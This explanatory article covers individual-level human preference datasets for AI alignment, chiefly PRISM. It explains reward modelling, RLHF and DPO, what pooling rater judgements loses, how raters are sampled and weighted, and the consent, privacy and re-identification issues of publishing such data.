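# Individual-level preference datasets and personalised AI alignment

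## What individual-level preference data are

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on human judgements. They show people, called raters, two or more candidate responses from a language model (a program that generates text), ask which is better, and adjust the model to produce more responses of the kind the raters chose. Individual-level preference data record these judgements with an identifier for the rater who gave each one. Pooled data omit the identifiers, as if one person had given all the judgements.

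The identifier matters because people disagree about what a good answer is, especially on religion, politics and morals. Personalised alignment aims to fit an AI system to its individual users, which requires knowing which judgements came from the same person. Anyone who wants one system for everybody also needs this information to find out whom it leaves dissatisfied.

### One record, and how it came about

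*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) presents PRISM, a public dataset of this kind. Several raters asked "Does God exist?", and three of them got the one-word reply "yes" from flan-t5-xxl, a Google model. One rater gave the reply 71 out of 100, and the other two gave it 17. The average is 35, so the reply would look mediocre in pooled data, though none of the three gave it that score. With rater identifiers, a researcher can see that one person rather liked the reply and two did not, and can look up what each of them had written about their own beliefs.

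Each PRISM conversation is a small structured file containing a conversation identifier, a code in place of the rater's name, the opening prompt, and the turns in order. Each response is listed with the name of the model that wrote it, a score from 1 to 100, and a flag for whether the rater scored it highest. A separate file has one row per rater, under the same code, so conversations can be matched to raters.

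The researchers collected these data between 22 November and 22 December 2023. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, and 1,396 of them held a total of 8,011 conversations with 21 models. The models, which included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, are now several generations old.

Every participant first completed a profile survey, giving details such as their age, religion and country, and describing how they used language models, if they did. They wrote a few sentences about their values and guiding principles. They also wrote what the researchers call a constitution, instructions in their own words for how an AI should behave and what it should avoid. Then they used sliders to rate how important various qualities were to them. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness each averaged between 86 and 90 out of 100, so there was little disagreement about them. The importance of a model reflecting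 the participant's own values or culture averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26, so answers covered most of the scale.

After the survey, the researchers asked each rater to have six conversations: two about anything at all, two about something important to them, and two about something people around them would argue over. The rater typed an opening prompt, and up to four different models replied. The rater scored each reply by dragging a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a number but did not display it, because raters who see their earlier numbers tend to anchor on them. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model, chosen at random if there was a tie. In each later turn, the rater scored two replies from that model, which differed because the software sampled them with some randomness. Conversations averaged 3.4 turns.

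At the end, raters scored the winning model's first reply on the same qualities as in the survey, scored how much each quality had mattered to their choice, and wrote a comment on the whole conversation. These later scores correlated only weakly with the survey answers. The topics and the task may explain some of the difference, but the weak correlation suggests that a person's profile is a poor substitute for observing their choices.

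PRISM contains 68,371 scored responses. A researcher can turn scores into a ranking but cannot recover scores from a ranking, and scores also record how strongly a person feels. However, scores are noisier, and two raters who like a response equally may give it 70 and 50. PRISM allows a rough check on this noise. In 44 cases, a rater received identical replies from two or more models, and the scores differed by 5.8 points on average. In 40 cases, different people scored the same reply to the same prompt, and the highest and lowest scores were 35.4 points apart on average. Many of these exchanges are just greetings, and raters can easily score identical replies consistently when they see them on the screen together. Even so, imprecise use of the sliders is unlikely to explain a sixfold difference.

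### How judgements train a model

Most methods start from the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden quality score, the reward, and that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two rewards, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. The chance is 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and 95% if it is higher by 3.

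Developers can't observe rewards directly, so they estimate them by training a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. In the usual method, described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the reward model starts as a copy of the language model with one extra layer on top to produce the number. For each pair in the data, the model is trained to reduce the penalty $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ is the reward for the response the rater preferred and $r_l$ is the reward for the other one. The penalty is 0.05 if the preferred response scores 3 higher than the other, 0.69 if they score the same, and 3.05 if the preferred response scores 3 lower.

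Developers then adjust the language model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the reward model scores each attempt. A second penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. Otherwise it could drift towards text unlike anything the raters saw, where the reward model's scores are no longer accurate. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

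Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model. Once the reward and the strength of the second penalty are fixed, there is an exact formula for the best possible language model. The formula also works in reverse, so that any language model's probabilities imply a reward. A response has a high implied reward if the model has become more likely to produce it than the starting version was. Putting the implied rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula gives direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves by reducing this penalty:

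$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_w}{q_w} - \beta \log \frac{p_l}{q_l}\right)$$

In this formula, $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the preferred and the other response to a prompt, $q_w$ and $q_l$ are the starting version's probabilities for the same responses, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to that version. At the start of training the two versions are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and the penalty is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred response while halving that of the other, the number in the large brackets rises from 0 to 0.14 and the penalty falls to 0.63. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order have the largest effect on training.

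*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as much simpler to implement and more stable to train than RLHF. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still presents both the reward model and DPO in this mathematical form.

Neither formula includes a variable for the rater, so each response to a given prompt has one reward, whoever is asking. Standard RLHF and standard DPO would not use raters' identities even if a developer had recorded them all.

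### What pooling loses

In each of two hypothetical towns, 100 people compare answer A with answer B. In the divided town, 50 people always prefer A and 50 always prefer B. In the indifferent town, nobody has a preference and everyone picks at random. Pooled data from either town show about 50 votes each way, so the Bradley-Terry model gives A and B roughly equal rewards in both. This fully describes preferences in the indifferent town, but it misses the split in the divided town, where any single answer disappoints half the people and a system that could tell the two groups apart would please everyone.

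In the general case described in *Judging with Confidence* (2025), each rater has their own probability of preferring B, and pooled votes estimate the average of those probabilities. Collecting more votes makes that estimate more precise but doesn't show how much the raters' probabilities vary. If everyone's view is fixed, as in the divided town, the average is the share of people who prefer B.

An identifier alone is not enough either. If each person votes once, a list of 100 codes with one vote beside each looks the same in both towns. Telling the towns apart requires a second judgement from the same people. If everyone votes twice, 50% of people in the divided town choose B both times, against about 25% in the indifferent town. Subtracting the square of B's overall share of the vote (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in both towns) leaves 0.25 in the divided town and about 0 in the indifferent town. This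 remainder is the variance between people, which is missing from the pooled count.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, build a correction to DPO on this arithmetic. It requires only that judgements come in pairs marked as coming from the same person. The raters can stay anonymous, and the two judgements can concern different questions, since a model trained on many such pairs can estimate how one person would have answered the same question twice. They also prove that when people differ in type, no method can reliably learn from anonymous comparisons which response has the highest average reward across the types, however many comparisons there are, because a comparison records which response someone preferred but not how much it mattered to them.

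*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical example of how pooling people's preferences can do harm. A company runs a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college, and trains it on customer feedback. Most of the customers have high incomes and prefer to read about things other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, but the students who needed the grant to afford college lose a great deal. The paper calls a rater's identity, or in this case income, "hidden context" because it affects the rater's judgement but isn't given to the reward model.

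Individual preferences can sometimes be recovered from data without rater identifiers. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) includes a toy experiment with such data, in which two raters have different tastes. Training a mixture of two models instead of a single model recovered what each rater liked. However, the method required assuming that there were two raters and specifying a model of how each one chose. With real data, no one knows how many groups there are. Even knowing the number would not help with the two towns, where the pooled data amount to a single number.

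Real raters fall somewhere between the towns. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) uses identifiers to measure how consistent each rater's answers are. For raters in the PluriHarms dataset, it compares how much a person's answers varied within one theme with how much they would have varied at random. Most raters were more consistent than chance, but to very different degrees, and they did not split into a reliable group and a careless one. So a developer cannot remove the inconsistency by dropping a few bad raters.

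### What the identifiers are for

The most obvious use of these data is to train a model, or part of one, on a single rater's judgements so that it gives that rater the answers they would have picked. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports experiments of this kind with PRISM and remarks that few datasets have the features this work requires.

Identifiers are just as useful to a developer who wants one model for everybody. In a pooled dataset, someone who supplies a thousand judgements has a hundred times the influence of someone who supplies ten, although nobody chose that weighting. With identifiers, the developer can count each person equally or give some groups more weight, and can publish the rule. Kirk and colleagues recommend being transparent about individual disagreements before deciding how to aggregate them.

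Researchers can also report the spread of opinion without training a model. Kirk and Hale (2024), in *How we can better align Large Language Models with diverse humans*, note that the models in PRISM rank differently among American participants than among Europeans. Publishing only one overall ranking hides that difference. Bertie Vidgen, who worked on PRISM with them, suggests asking "Who has it been aligned to?" instead of whether a model is aligned.

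### Why earlier datasets left identities out

According to *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), the field's working assumption is that raters are noisy instruments that all measure the same quantity. If that were true, a rater's identity would matter only for finding unreliable raters.

The early papers mostly proceed on this basis, although their own agreement rates fit it poorly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) acknowledges that its questions have no unambiguous right answer. When its researchers picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters agreed on 72% of comparisons. Taking the most common of three raters' labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, which is an improvement only if the researchers are right. The researchers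 agreed with each other about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons and about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, so discussion probably produced part of the standard they were applying.

OpenAI went further for InstructGPT and selected raters with a screening test, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). It wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups, but the chosen raters still judged on behalf of others. They agreed 72.6% of the time. The paper calls this quite high, though it means that two selected and trained raters differed on more than one comparison in four.

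Standard training did not use identifiers, and releasing them carries a privacy risk, so developers lost nothing by leaving them out. HelpSteer2, a public dataset from 2024, contains only combined scores, so Jha had to drop it from a study of disagreement. Jha also dropped PRISM because, in Jha's account, no two of its raters judge the same item. The 40 cases above are exceptions, but they are very few among 68,371 scored responses.

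The developers often knew which person had made each judgement. *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web, reports that 56 contractors supplied the data and that five of them supplied about half.

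## Choosing whose judgements to collect

A developer who hires raters has to decide which population the raters should represent. This might be the product's current users, the adults of one country, everyone the product could affect, or experts in a subject. These populations overlap but want different things, and hiring more raters from one doesn't bring the results closer to what another wants.

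Early developers seem to have chosen raters largely by convenience. Kirk and colleagues compared the raters behind several well-known systems. The 28 people who supplied over 80% of the feedback for Anthropic's 2022 assistant all lived in the United States. Among the InstructGPT raters who answered a demographic survey, 22% lived in Bangladesh, 22% in the Philippines and 17% in the US. The same comparison is impossible for most newer models because, according to an analysis cited in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), developers of major models almost stopped reporting their raters' backgrounds after 2022.

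### Breadth, depth and the platform

A quota fixes how many raters to recruit from each group, and census matching sets quotas in proportion to the groups' shares of a country's population. With a fixed budget, a researcher can recruit many people in one country, which allows comparisons between groups there, or a few people in each of many countries. If 300 randomly chosen people split about evenly on a question, the margin of error is roughly 6 percentage points, compared with 22 points for 20 people. Covering 75 countries with 300 people each would take 22,500 raters, fifteen times as many as PRISM had.

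PRISM tried to get some of both. It recruited people through 33 separate studies on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The US and UK studies each had 300 places, the minimum for a sample that Prolific matches to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Prolific did not offer matched samples elsewhere, so in the other studies PRISM balanced men and women where it could, capped each country at 100 places and spread the places across world regions.

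Without the caps, people from a few countries would have filled the dataset. The researchers required fluent English and wanted people who still lived in the country of their birth. Prolific had about 100,000 such workers, 70% of them in the US or the UK. All 6,584 in Africa were in South Africa. The study for Asia had 32 eligible workers, and the 18 who took part lived in Japan or South Korea.

PRISM still leans heavily towards rich English-speaking countries. Nearly half of its 1,500 participants lived in the US or the UK, 65% were white, 59% had a university degree and 7% were 65 or older. There were 31 Muslims and five Hindus. Despite the screening, some participants no longer lived in the country where they were born, and more than half of the 75 birth countries have no residents in the dataset. The US is the only one of the world's six most populous countries with residents in it.

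The task's requirements also excluded some people. Instructions were in English, as was about 99% of the resulting text, and participants needed a laptop or desktop computer, so anyone who goes online only by phone could not take part. Other datasets limit participation differently. For Community Alignment, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a data-labelling company hired 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

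Even the census-matched samples missed their targets. Cyberattacks interrupted some participants, who returned to finish after Prolific had given their places to others, and the studies ended with 386 people in the US and 341 in the UK. Prolific also reassigns places that fill slowly, such as those for people over 65. It matches each trait separately, so a sample can have the right shares of women and Black people but too few Black women.

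Kirk and colleagues tried to correct this afterwards by drawing 300 people from each sample in census proportions. The quota for Black women aged 18 to 24 was 0.83 of a person, and there were no Asian women aged 45 to 54 to fill theirs. They ended with 230 people in the US and 243 in the UK, and some groups' shares were still off by up to about 7 percentage points. The US sample still had too many white people and the UK sample too few people over 65. Smaller samples are also more likely to be unrepresentative in ways that nobody measured, such as income or politics.

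### Who rates, what they discuss and which model wins

PRISM's raters wrote their own prompts, so recruitment also influenced which questions the dataset contains. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether age, gender, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted who raised each one. After they controlled for conversation type, 11% of the associations were significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. For example, older people asked more about elections and travel, and people born in the US asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. But most subjects came up across demographic groups. Of 273 small groups of near-identical prompts from different people, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as random groups of the same size.

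The first of two experiments on sampling tested whether the ranking of the 21 models depends on who rates them. To balance the types of conversation, the researchers used 1,246 participants and 6,669 conversations. They turned the scores for the first replies into head-to-head results, counting scores within five points of each other as a tie.

Their ranking method works like a long series of challenges. It starts with any model as champion and draws a challenger at random. The challenger takes over with a probability equal to its share of wins against the champion, and then the method draws another challenger. A model's score is the fraction of time it spends as champion in the long run. If there were only two models and A won 60% of their contests, A would score 0.6.

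The models' ranking changed with the subject of conversation. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects and poorly when people could talk about anything, while Claude 2 did the reverse. The ranking also changed with participants' region. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, Llama-7b fell seven among those from Asia, and Mistral-7b rose seven among those from Africa.

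The regional shifts may not reflect differences in taste. When the researchers drew 100 participants at random in the same experiment, the top ten models scored nearly the same, so a different draw could easily reorder them. PRISM has only 60 people born in Asia and 118 born in Africa, 91 of them in South Africa, so some of the seven-place moves may be chance. People in different regions also talk about different subjects, and a model that handles one subject badly will rank lower wherever that subject is popular.

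### When some people choose for everyone

In the second experiment, Kirk and colleagues looked at what happens to people who had no say in the choice of model. They had each group pick a favourite from the 21 existing models because training a new model on each group's feedback, though ideal, was too big a project.

The researchers drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from the US census-matched sample. In three further versions, they drew 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 and over. For each group drawn, they selected the model its members rated highest on average. They then calculated that model's average rating among everyone in the sample, and separately among people who were not men, people who were not white and people under 45. They repeated the draws many times to get a range of outcomes for each way of sampling. They also ran the procedure using how often people picked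 a model when its reply was among those shown, instead of its average rating.

Smaller samples more often picked a model that the population liked less. A sample of 100 men also did worse for the US sample as a whole than 100 people drawn from everyone. For any target average rating, the men's choice was no more likely to reach it, and for some targets it was less likely. Drawing from a single group tended to lower the ratings given by people outside it.

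The white-only draws appeared to do better for the population as a whole than representative draws of the same size, but worse for people who were not white. Both can happen at once. Suppose that 75% of a population is white and that changing the model raises white people's average rating by 2 points and lowers everyone else's by 4. The overall average rises by half a point (0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 4), so a developer who tracked only that average would record an improvement.

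No model came close to pleasing everyone. When the model that US participants chose most often was among the four replies shown, they picked it only 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. Its share could only be lower if participants saw replies from all 20 rivals at once.

The result shows that none of these models was most people's first choice, even from a short list. The other 55% were not necessarily badly served, since someone who narrowly prefers another reply loses little. The figure also averages over each person's conversations, so a person who chose the model in one conversation and rejected it in the next counts as half.

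The results were similar for the UK and when the researchers filled in estimated ratings for models that a participant had never seen. But samples this small may differ in traits that nobody recorded. The experiment also can't separate the effect of a group's tastes on its choices from the effect of the conversations it holds.

### What later work adds

PRISM's rankings from 2023 are no guide to which model to use now, but changing the raters still changes the results. Jha studied MultiPref, a dataset in which two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of responses. On 2,885 pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The experts' verdict still differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these pairs, and on 9.2% they chose opposite winners. Because only two raters of each kind judged each pair, the data can't show how often two other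 experts would have contradicted the first two, so part of this gap may reflect differences between individuals rather than between experts and crowdworkers.

Despite these disagreements, every group of judges ranked the six models in the same order. Jha attributes this largely to how far apart the models were. Switching groups typically moved a model's win rate by about 2 percentage points, which is enough to swap models with close win rates. If the models were evenly spaced over the same range, the chance of at least one change in the order would be 28% with six models, 86% with ten and over 99.9% with twenty. PRISM ranked 21 models, so some were likely to change places whenever the raters changed, and such changes alone are weak evidence of regional taste.

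Developers can also change the population of raters after collecting the data, perhaps without meaning to, by removing those who seem careless. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. The inconsistency leaned in one direction, so removing these people changed the result as well as reducing the noise.

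Replacing human raters with a language model is also a choice of population. Jha tested three language models as judges on MultiPref, and all three agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The reason is unknown, though one untested possibility is that the judges had learned from crowdworkers' preferences.

### Correcting the balance with weights

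When some groups are over-represented, a researcher can give their members less weight. Each member's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Suppose 900 raters come from a group that makes up 70% of the population and 100 from a group that makes up the other 30%. Each member of the larger group gets a weight of 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78, and each member of the smaller group gets 0.3 / 0.1, or 3.

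Weighting can reverse a result. If 60% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller group prefer response A, A wins with 56% of the unweighted vote but loses with 48% after weighting.

Weighting makes the estimate less certain, because the result now depends more on a few people. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted raters who would give the same precision:

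$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{900 \times 0.778^2 + 100 \times 3^2} \approx 692$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of rater $i$, and the formula assumes that opinions vary about as much in one group as in the other. The researcher paid 1,000 raters but got the precision of 692 equally weighted ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 had come from the smaller group, each would have a weight of 30, and the effective sample size would fall to about 105.

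To use the weights in training, a developer should divide each person's weight by the number of judgements they supplied, then multiply the penalty for each of those judgements by the result. Without the division, people who supplied more judgements would have too much influence. In Community Alignment, for example, the median rater completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249.

Weighting can't correct for a group with no participants, because the group's share of the sample is zero and no weight exists. PRISM, for example, had no Asian women aged 45 to 54. A researcher could merge this group with Asian women aged 35 to 44, but that assumes the two age groups think alike, which can't be tested without data from the older group.

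The problem also arises, less visibly, within groups that did take part. Suppose a tenth of the smaller group in the example holds a certain religious view, but those people don't speak English, so none of them is among the 100. Giving each of the 100 a weight of 3 still leaves that view with no votes and triples the influence of the group's English speakers.

### Does a balanced sample represent people's values?

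Balancing a sample by age, gender and ethnicity makes it representative of people's values only if participants think like non-participants with the same combination of those traits. There is often little reason to expect that. If a country split evenly on a moral question in every age group and every ethnic group, but its online workers split 70 to 30, a perfectly balanced sample of those workers would also split 70 to 30.

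Matching a sample on more traits helps if those traits are related to the opinions being collected. Sentience Institute, which surveys public attitudes to AI, describes Prolific's ordinary samples as convenience samples, meaning they consist of whoever is available and willing. Prolific's representative samples can use quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation, but Sentience Institute also uses survey panels that match region, education and income. PRISM did not match on political affiliation, region, education or income. Matching on traits, however many, also doesn't remove the difference between people who do paid online tasks and people who would never sign up for them.

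The categories are also crude. PRISM's participants described their ethnicity in 264 ways, which the researchers reduced to a handful of groups. Of the 50 participants born in the Middle East, 47 were born in Israel, so an average for the region would be almost entirely an Israeli average. People in the same group don't necessarily agree either, so researchers have to measure how much a person's background reveals about their judgements, which they can't learn just by filling a quota.

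Defenders of balanced samples can accept all of this, because they see balance as a check on exclusion and not as a claim about how any individual thinks. A quota for women ensures that if women tend to object to something, some of them are there to object. It does not assume that women agree with one another. The second PRISM experiment supports this defence. People left out of the choice of model tended to get one they liked less, and nobody had to predict their preferences to find that out.

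The defence works for recruitment, but it doesn't justify everything developers might do with a balanced sample. It doesn't justify treating a group's average as each member's opinion, or claiming that a model reflects a nation's values because 300 of that nation's online workers matched the census. It also covers only the traits that someone thought to balance, so a quota for ethnicity would not have revealed that PRISM left out people without a computer.

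## Consent, pay and privacy

Someone who agrees to rate chatbot replies may be agreeing to several uses of their ratings, and consent to one use doesn't imply consent to the others. Researchers can analyse the ratings, publish them for anyone to download, or link them to the same person's answers in a later study. A company can train a commercial model on them. A developer can use them to build a model that predicts what that particular person would like or say. A person might be happy to contribute to an average in a journal article but object to a program that imitates them.

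### What PRISM's raters agreed to

Kirk and colleagues showed every PRISM participant a consent form, approved by an Oxford ethics committee, that covered research, public release and future studies. Participants learned that the researchers would store their answers under a numeric code and later publish them. They could decline any demographic question, and they had 14 days after submitting their answers to withdraw them by email. They could stop at any time, but they lost the pay for any stage they left partway through.

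The form didn't mention training AI models, but the dataset's terms allow people who download it to use it to develop AI systems, including language models. The licence for the participants' writing permits commercial use with attribution, but the licence for the chatbots' replies does not.

For the follow-up experiment, *PRISM-X*, the researchers asked returning participants to consent to the new study and to linking it with their earlier data. They also modelled these participants in three ways: a vector (a list of numbers learned from each person's ratings), a profile written by GPT-4o, and a simulated user, with GPT-4o playing the participant. The vectors probably existed before participants signed the second form, since participants tested the finished models in a session of about an hour. The 2023 form mentioned future studies, but that phrase gives little idea of what the researchers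 later built.

Training can also produce a model of a rater as a by-product. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) adds to DPO one number per rater for how strongly that person favours some feature of a response, such as its length or a name that suggests an ethnic group. This is meant to stop the language model from learning the bias, but it also gives each rater something like a prejudice score.

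Chat services ask for permission through their general terms, which they often revise. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic trained on conversations from the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Claude unless users turned this off, and by default they left out business customers' data. A ChatGPT user who gave a reply a thumbs up or down allowed OpenAI to train on the whole conversation, even with training turned off. PRISM, by contrast, required participants to tick a box to take part. However, the chat services did mention model training, and they did not put users' conversations in a public dataset.

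### Why a pseudonym is weak protection

PRISM's public survey file lists each rater's age band, gender, ethnicity, religion and country of birth next to their code. Six age bands, three genders, six ethnic groups, five religious groups and 75 countries give 40,500 possible combinations for 1,500 people. If people were spread evenly across these combinations, about 96% would share theirs with no one else. The true share is lower because participants cluster. Even so, 23 of the birth countries have only one participant each, so those 23 people are unique in the file by country of birth alone.

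The file also gives country of residence, education, marital status and employment, along with participants' own descriptions of their ethnicity and religion. There are 137 different wordings for religion alone. Merging the 75 countries into ten regions would provide only limited privacy protection, because it would still leave 5,400 possible combinations, more than three per person.

Someone would need outside information to identify a participant, even one whose details are unique in the dataset. Only one PRISM participant was born in Brazil, for example, but so were about 200 million other people. A colleague who knew that this person had taken part might find their row from their age and birthplace, then read what they had asked about abortion or their marriage. A stranger would have to rely mostly on the text of the conversations.

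The average rater wrote roughly 400 words across about 20 prompts of 13 words each and about six comments of 29 words each, plus two short statements in the survey. A single 13-word prompt would identify few people, but the code joins everything a person wrote and attaches it to their profile. That link also makes the data useful for studying individuals. Other datasets also contain text that could help identify people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that 44% of the judgements in Community Alignment come with a written explanation.

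Kirk and colleagues searched the text with software that detects phone numbers and email addresses. It flagged 167 texts by participants, but the researchers read them and found no personal details. Such software would miss less standard identifying details, such as a participant's mention of being the only vet on a particular island.

PRISM's terms also forbid users to re-identify anyone, including by combining the dataset with other sources. This gives honest researchers a clear rule and the dataset's owners grounds for complaint if someone publishes a name. It does little to stop someone who works in private and never intended to follow the terms. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the risk of re-identification remains.

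### What language models can identify

People could be re-identified from anonymised data before language models existed. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that postcode, birth date and gender were enough to single out 87% of the US population. Other researchers matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews using a handful of each person's preferences. Those attacks needed structured data or a lot of skilled work. Language models can work from ordinary text, and in one of Lermen and colleagues' experiments each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

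The closest test of whether raters could be re-identified from their data uses 1,250 interviews about using AI at work, which Anthropic published in December 2025 with some details removed. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific scientific works. Lermen and colleagues identified nine of 33 scientists and got two wrong, though they had to judge the matches by hand. Scientists are easy to identify because they publish descriptions of their work. Across all 1,250 interviews, Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) counts 53, including cases where the evidence pointed to a small group, such as a paper's co-authors.

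At a rate of 3.4%, about 50 of PRISM's 1,500 participants would be identifiable. This is only a rough estimate. The interviewees described their jobs at length and PRISM's participants did not, but PRISM includes demographic profiles and covers more of people's lives.

People who have written a lot online are much easier to identify. Lermen and colleagues correctly named 67% of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, and 90% of the names they gave were right. All of these users had publicly linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles, so they were probably easier to identify than most, even with the links removed.

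*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify an author from a single text without web access. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public, and the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on fewer than 2% of texts whose authors it had rated as completely unfamiliar. A rater who posts a lot online may therefore be recognisable from a paragraph, but one who rarely posts is unlikely to be identified by this method.

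Removing names from a transcript may not stop a model from identifying the person. Wen and Li wrote synthetic interviews based on real people, so they knew the right answers. They took a sample of transcripts that models had identified and masked the names of people, places and organisations. Of these transcripts, 85.3% were still identified by at least one model. Replacing true details with plausible false ones halved the models' average accuracy, but it would spoil the data for studying how people's backgrounds affect their judgements.

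A developer can lower the risk of people being identified by publishing only the data a method needs. The correction to DPO by Shirali and colleagues, for example, needs pairs of judgements from the same person, so a dataset for it could give each pair a new code. Personalised fine-tuning needs all of a person's judgements together, so a developer could publish the ratings and make researchers apply for access to the profiles and free text. Developers have to take these steps before release, because nobody can recall downloaded copies, and later models may identify people whom today's models can't.

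### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's very similar version apply to personal data. They exclude anonymous data but normally cover pseudonymised data, which can be linked to a person using separately stored information. The PRISM researchers matched 530 returning participants to their ratings from two years earlier, so a link between the ratings and the people who gave them must still have existed.

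The legal position of someone who only downloads the dataset is less clear. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025 that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for every recipient. It depends on whether the recipient has means of identifying people that they could reasonably be expected to use. As language models make identification easier, recipients will find it harder to argue that they have no such means.

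The GDPR lets organisations process data about ethnicity, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation only under specific exceptions, such as explicit consent or research with suitable safeguards. PRISM records ethnicity and religion directly. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data which reveal such facts indirectly also count, so a record of a person's preferred answers about God or abortion may fall under these rules.

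The GDPR may soon change. The European Commission proposed amendments to it in November 2025 as part of a package. According to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026), the package is intended to cut businesses' compliance costs. Member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the governments want to keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation.

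They also want to make personal data more available for AI training, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The privacy group noyb argues in *AI* that this creates massive loopholes. The existing rules apply until the Council and the European Parliament negotiate and adopt a final text.

### What withdrawal can undo

PRISM's maintainers promise to remove a participant's entries within 30 days of verifying the participant's identity. They set no deadline for requests, whereas the consent form allowed 14 days. They can delete entries from the official dataset but not from other people's copies. The participant also has to show which entries are theirs, which is difficult unless someone has kept the link between codes and accounts.

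A developer can easily delete a per-user vector. The model then uses a general vector for that person, as it would for a new user. But the person's ratings also helped train the rest of the model, and deleting the vector leaves that part unchanged.

One person's data is much harder to remove from the shared weights, the numbers inside the model that serve all users, because no part of them corresponds to a single person. The surest way is to retrain the model without that data. The average PRISM rater supplied 49 scored responses, or 0.07% of the total, so the new model would probably behave almost exactly like the old one. A developer might conclude that retraining is a waste of money. The rater could reply that they had withdrawn permission to use their data, and that the size of the effect doesn't matter.

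Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, so a developer can argue for keeping a model it has already trained. The argument is weaker if the model can reproduce or recognise what the person wrote. Desai and colleagues point out that deleting one's writing from the web doesn't remove it from existing models.

A consent form could explain these differences in a few lines. For example, it could say that people can have their rows and vectors deleted at any time, but can keep their data out of the shared weights only if they ask before training begins.

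### Which uses raters find acceptable

At the end of the *PRISM-X* experiment, the researchers asked the 530 participants about six ways of personalising an AI. Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to show how far they agreed that each method would be useful, leave them in control and feel comfortable. The average of the three answers gives an acceptability score.

| Method | What the AI would learn from | Acceptability |
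|---|---|---|
| Stated preferences | Instructions the user has written | 76 |
| Ratings of outputs | The user's scores or rankings of its answers | 73 |
| Full chat history | All the user's previous conversations | 64 |
| Demographics | Age, gender, education and similar facts | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics | Mood, personality or mental health | 50 |
| Physiological responses | Facial expressions or eye movements, seen through a camera | 36 |

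The two methods that use people's explicit judgements averaged 74.2, and the four that infer what people want averaged 52.5. The size of this gap depends partly on which methods the researchers included, because watching users through a camera was very unpopular and lowered the second average. Chat history and demographics alone averaged about 62, still 12 points below the explicit methods.

Participants also rated chat history higher for usefulness (about 71) than for comfort (62) or control (58).

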